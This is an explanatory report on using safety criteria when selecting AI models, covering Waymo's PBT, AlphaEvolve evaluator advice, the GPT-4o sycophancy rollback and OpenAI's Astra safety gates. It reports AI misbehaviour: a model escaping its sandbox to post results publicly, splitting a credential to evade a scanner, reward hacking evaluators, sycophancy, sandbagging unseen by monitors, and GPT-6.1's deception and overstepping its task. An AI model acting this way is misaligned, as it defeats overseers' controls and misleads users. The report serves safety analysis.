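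A safety test that compares each version only with its parent can let safety decline gradually, because the reference point moves with each generation. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical software, where this is called "bio-creep". The developer can prevent it by also comparing every version with the original ancestor and with an absolute limit. Cai and colleagues derive a bound on how far an agent's results can move from those of the first version, but the bound is theoretical.

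After the search, the developer can retest the winner's saved ancestors on held-out cases, much as Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking at three points in one lineage. This doesn't have to take much computation. If the winning line is as short as those Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, a 1,000-case test would typically need no more than about 6,000 runs.

It is useful to compare a lineage's results on the test that guided selection with its results on the held-out test. If the violation rate falls from 4% to 1% on the selection test but stays near 4% on the held-out test, the lineage has adapted to the selection test without becoming safer. The edit where the two results first diverge is the one to inspect, and the version before it may be a good place to restart the search. But restarting there uses the held-out results to choose a parent, so the next final test will need new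 cases.

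## How AI laboratories use safety criteria in selection

AI laboratories publish little about how they choose between candidates during training. One of the few detailed accounts of a safety requirement inside population-based training (PBT) is from 2019 and concerns self-driving cars. For frontier language models, laboratories mostly describe how they judge finished candidates.

### Pedestrian detection at Waymo

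The self-driving car company Waymo worked with DeepMind to train a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in sensor data (Chen, 2019, *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*). They wanted to use population-based training (PBT) to reduce false positives (detections of people who aren't there) while keeping recall (the share of people in a scene that the network finds) above 99%.

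A network that drew boxes everywhere would have perfect recall but be useless, so the developers also needed to measure false positives. Population-based training (PBT) can rank networks directly by how few false positives they produce at high recall, a measure that gradient descent can't easily optimise.

PBT reduced false positives by 24% compared with a hand-tuned network, and recall stayed high. Suppose, for illustration, that both networks find 990 of the 1,000 people in a set of scenes, and the hand-tuned network also reports 500 people who aren't there. The PBT network would make 380 such false reports, so 72% of its detections would be real, compared with 66% for the hand-tuned network. A network trained with the new schedule also outperformed Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources.

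Chen doesn't explain how the ranking combined the two measures. Waymo could have discarded every network below 99% recall, or it could have adjusted how confident each network had to be before drawing a box until recall was exactly 99%, and then compared false positives. The second method would keep every network in the competition but put them all at the limit, and about half would fall slightly below it on new scenes.

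A network with an average recall above 99% can also have a dangerous weakness. If cyclists are 5% of the people in the test, a network could miss one cyclist in eight and still meet the target, as long as it missed fewer than 0.4% of everyone else. Waymo's cars use several networks and other methods to detect people, so a car might still detect someone this network missed.

The test that decided each competition had to be realistic, because PBT would copy whichever networks did well on it. It also had to be fast, because PBT needed results every 15 minutes, whereas researchers usually evaluate a network only occasionally during training. Waymo therefore spread the evaluation over hundreds of machines. A smaller test would have been faster but less reliable. With 1,000 people in the test, the standard error of a 99% recall is about 0.3 percentage points, so a network with a true recall of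 98.7% could easily appear to meet the target. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.1 points.

Waymo trained the networks on one set of examples, had them compete on a second, and checked their final performance on a third that it had used for neither. With an evaluation every 15 minutes, the second set could influence selection up to 96 times a day. Chen doesn't state which set the 24% comes from, or whether Waymo used the third set again for later models.

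PBT's ranking by short-term performance was a problem here too, so Waymo divided the population into "niches", groups whose members competed only with one another. It also tried "fitness sharing", which gives unusual networks an advantage. If selection includes a safety limit, only networks that meet it should get this advantage. Otherwise, a network that fails to detect pedestrians could survive because its failures are unusual.

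### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

By July 2026, any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Customers run the evaluator on their own machines, which lets them keep their code private. This also leaves them to decide whether to include a safety criterion, and outsiders will rarely see what they chose.

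Google does publish advice on designing the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* names three risks.

One problem with a combined score is that the search may raise a single part of it and neglect the rest. Google's remedy is to lower that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* also recommends dividing each measure by its starting value, so that all of them begin at 1. This stops a measure from dominating because of its units, but one measure can still dominate later in the search. Suppose the score adds accuracy, safety and speed. A program that becomes four times as fast and half as safe, with the same accuracy, goes from 3 points to 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5.

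The search can also favor programs that violate a constraint if doing so raises their score by more than the penalty lowers it. Google recommends making the penalty weight much larger and, if that fails, adding to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score. That addition affects only what the language model proposes, so a program that violates the constraint anyway will still rank highly unless the evaluator rejects it. Zhou and colleagues also found that warnings in the prompt did not prevent the weaknesses they studied.

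The remaining risk is that a program exploits the evaluator, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google advises users to fix the random seeds, so that every program faces the same conditions, and to validate the winners on held-out data after the search. Fixed seeds prevent a program from passing by drawing easy cases, but programs can adapt to fixed cases, as Ofria's organisms did. Testing on held-out data can reveal this adaptation. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* also calls for a strict split between training and validation data when the candidate produces a model.

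Google also lists general checks. The last column of this table gives examples of tricks that each check would miss.

| Check | What it is meant to catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reject code that uses certain commands, such as those that reach the operating system | Tampering with files or other programs | A trick that needs only ordinary arithmetic |
| Confirm that code outside the permitted section is unchanged | Edits to protected code | A misleading change inside the permitted section |
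| Run the program twice on the same input | Results that depend on chance | A cheat that works the same way every time |
| Look for programs that finish in microseconds | Stored answers | Stored answers with a delay added |
| Keep the scoring code where the language model can't see it | Exploits based on reading the code | Exploits found by trial and error |

The second check would have caught the program in Poudel and colleagues' experiment that changed a section marked as off limits. The last check would not have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that defeated a hidden detector. Google gives no figures on how often any of these measures works, but they require few resources and target tricks that other searches have produced.

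### Hard limits and partial credit

The order of the tests determines which unsafe programs can become parents. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three stages.

1. The evaluator checks the program's syntax and security without running its main code. A failure ends the evaluation with an enormous penalty, such as −10¹².
2. The evaluator runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many tests of correct behaviour it passes.
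3. If the program is correct, the evaluator measures its performance.

A program that fails either of the first two stages earns no performance points, much as under Deb's feasibility rules. But the second stage gives partial credit. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties that shrink as the program gets closer to meeting them. A program that passes four of five tests would score 0.8 rather than be excluded, because excluding it would discard useful information.

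This is good advice for ordinary bugs, but it is riskier if the fifth test checks whether the program asks before deleting data, because a program that doesn't ask remains a possible parent. The first stage can't catch this, since it doesn't run the program's main code. A user who wants a hard limit could instead score that failure at −100,000, which Google suggests as an effective penalty for reward hacking, and keep partial credit for the other tests.

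Google's advice on breaking ties offers another way to put safety first. When a search is looking for a program that plays a game, Google suggests scoring the number of matches won plus a fraction, always below 1, for the points scored within them. No number of points can then outweigh a win. For safety, the same formula would be

score = safety cases passed + 0.9 × (task score / 100).

With 200 safety cases, E scores 199.63, F scores 199.54 and D scores 197.68. The search maximises a single number, but the six candidates are still ranked in strict lexicographic order. AlphaEvolve can also maintain a Pareto front, but Google recommends starting with one score because it is easier to understand and debug.

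The evaluator's reports can also weaken a safety test. AlphaEvolve puts details of failures into later prompts so that the language model can avoid repeating them. This is useful when a program has crashed, but if a report quotes the exact safety case a program failed, the model can change the program to pass that case and leave everything else the same.

In *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, AlphaEvolve looks for good settings for fine-tuning a language model, and each candidate trains for 200 steps. A failed run scores −100 and comes with an explanation, such as that it ran out of memory. With this feedback, the search tends to stop proposing settings that don't work after a few generations.

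The example measures loss, perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text) and training time, but not safety. Shao and colleagues found that models can lose safeguards while training on data with no explicitly harmful content, so the settings with the lowest loss may not best preserve those safeguards. A developer could test every candidate on a fixed set of harmful requests and reject settings that made the model less safe than before fine-tuning. The test could also include harmless requests to detect excessive refusals.

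Another Google system, the AI co-scientist, also uses safety reviews in its search. Language-model agents propose research hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and revise the better ones. The system reviews each hypothesis for safety, even if the scientist's overall goal seemed harmless, and excludes those it considers unsafe from the tournament. The review is therefore a hard filter on which hypotheses can become parents. Its weakness is that it relies on a language model to judge what is unsafe, so a dangerous idea described in harmless terms could pass and be used to produce new hypotheses.

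### What laboratories disclose about frontier models

No laboratory appears to have published an account of training a frontier language model with PBT. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* lists published recipes from 2022 to June 2026 for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and none of them includes PBT. Many come from laboratories that release their models' weights, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do internally. PBT may be absent because training many copies of a model at once is expensive.

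Meta's 2024 training method for Llama 3 partly resembled evolution. In each of six rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model filtered them, and Meta trained on the answers that remained. The best models from one round became the starting point for the next. If Meta considered safety results when choosing the best models, those results influenced every later round. For the earlier Llama 2, Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

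Several laboratories now train specialist models and combine them. The procedure, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, works as follows.

1. The developer trains a separate model for each field, such as mathematics or coding.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the fields.
3. At every word or part of a word, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the specialist for that field.

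Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 used about six specialists in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten in April. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra went through the whole process twice, with updated specialists the second time. According to Interconnects, the method has spread partly because training one model on everything eventually improves some skills at the expense of others.

In distillation, the specialists don't compete for a place in the next round, so it isn't a form of evolution. But a student can inherit unsafe behaviour from a specialist, as a merged model can from its parents. If a coding specialist has stopped asking for confirmation before it deletes files, the student can learn to do the same. Testing each specialist for safety before distillation would work like a safety condition on parent models. The recipe summaries don't mention such a test, but they are short and may well have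 left it out.

Developers also save copies of a model at different points in training, called checkpoints, and choose which to develop further. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that testing several checkpoints for safety can help, but laboratories rarely publish the rule they used to choose or the checkpoints they rejected.

### The 2025 sycophancy reversal

One of the most detailed public accounts of a selection error concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI then used in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

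OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built model updates. Researchers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate. This resembles one round of evolution, with variation, testing and recombination, although people chose the changes.

The changes in this update included new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer that selects changes one at a time can't tell how they will interact, so it needs to repeat the safety tests on the combination.

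OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. The model did well on tests of general behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

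The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI was partly judging the model by whether it pleased people, which the thumbs-up signal had already rewarded in training. The expert testers were a more independent check, although none of them had instructions to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. These changes affect which candidates reach users. OpenAI also announced a change that affects what future candidates are like. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company was revising how it used feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

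### When a gate shapes later models

A release gate determines whether people may use a candidate model. It doesn't change the candidate, and it affects later models only if the developer acts on the result. Selection for descendants determines which candidates, data or training methods the next model will come from. A model that fails the gate can still have descendants, for instance if the developer trains it further or uses its answers as training data for another model.

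*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a gate that did influence training. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while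 the program ran.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. To test the safeguards, it replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

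This was a sensible way to repair the model, but the replay used situations like those that had guided the repair, so its success is stronger evidence about the known failures than about new ones. The weeks of normal use were a more independent test, though they involved few users and relied on the monitor and people to detect problems.

OpenAI has also moved its safety gates to earlier stages. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* barred the release of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. It required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them. These thresholds measure what a model could do, not how often it misbehaves. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in 2026, and OpenAI released it with additional protections.

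In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI overhauled its controls in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume. By September, a model based on Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage, before public release.

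OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement can directly affect later models, because a run that stops produces no further versions. OpenAI presents the proposal as an early guideline and is still developing the framework.

### Using the same tests on successive models

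According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), the company repeated earlier jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, to check that old weaknesses had not returned, and also ran new attacks. Half of the prompts in the fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. In longer conversations, OpenAI used attackers quite different from those in training.

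Holding out an attacker shows whether the model can resist unfamiliar attacks, but comparisons with older models are still unfair because OpenAI designed these prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those models to score lower. Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe, and each independently fails 10% of difficult prompts. If the developer builds a test from the prompts that the old model failed, the new one will pass 90% of them and seem much safer. Some of OpenAI's other safety tests have the same problem, because it built them around cases that existing models handled badly.

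On tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so part of the gain may apply only to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. The company also worked with Gray Swan, an outside security firm, on separate tests.

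OpenAI retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. Retiring the tests removes one way of noticing if an old safeguard breaks.

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have influenced the model's training, though they can influence the next model's. OpenAI also stated in the revision that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

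One disputed test used difficult cybersecurity problems in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in the software that ran the test, where a model could take it only by going outside the task. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. This is a fair objection to treating a pass as proof of alignment, but it applies to nearly any behavioural test and isn't evidence that Astra was pretending.

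There is some evidence that safety training makes models more aware of tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models not to act covertly. After the training, explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Covert behaviour became less common, but the researchers acknowledged that awareness of being tested could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's system card reports a related problem with Astra. When researchers instructed it to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

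It also matters how many candidates have already been tested the same way, which laboratories rarely disclose. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the release, states that the next version, GPT-6.1, already existed and could largely be trained within a week. At that pace, a developer could run dozens of new versions a year through the same tests.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

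On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

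The gate stopped a strong model because of a safety result. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability is closely related to one of the model's faults. An agent that doesn't stop to ask finishes more tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks can favour both the ability and the fault. OpenAI gave the alignment results priority this time, whereas in 2025 it had let good results from users outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

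The decision's effect on later models depends on what OpenAI did next. If it discarded GPT-6.1 and returned to an earlier checkpoint, the tests excluded GPT-6.1 as a parent of later models. If it kept training GPT-6.1 until the deception scores improved, the faults could have become rarer or merely harder to detect. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge how much its test results show, an outsider would need to know which route OpenAI took, how many versions it tried, and whether GPT-6.2 also passed tests that were not used to correct GPT-6.1's faults.
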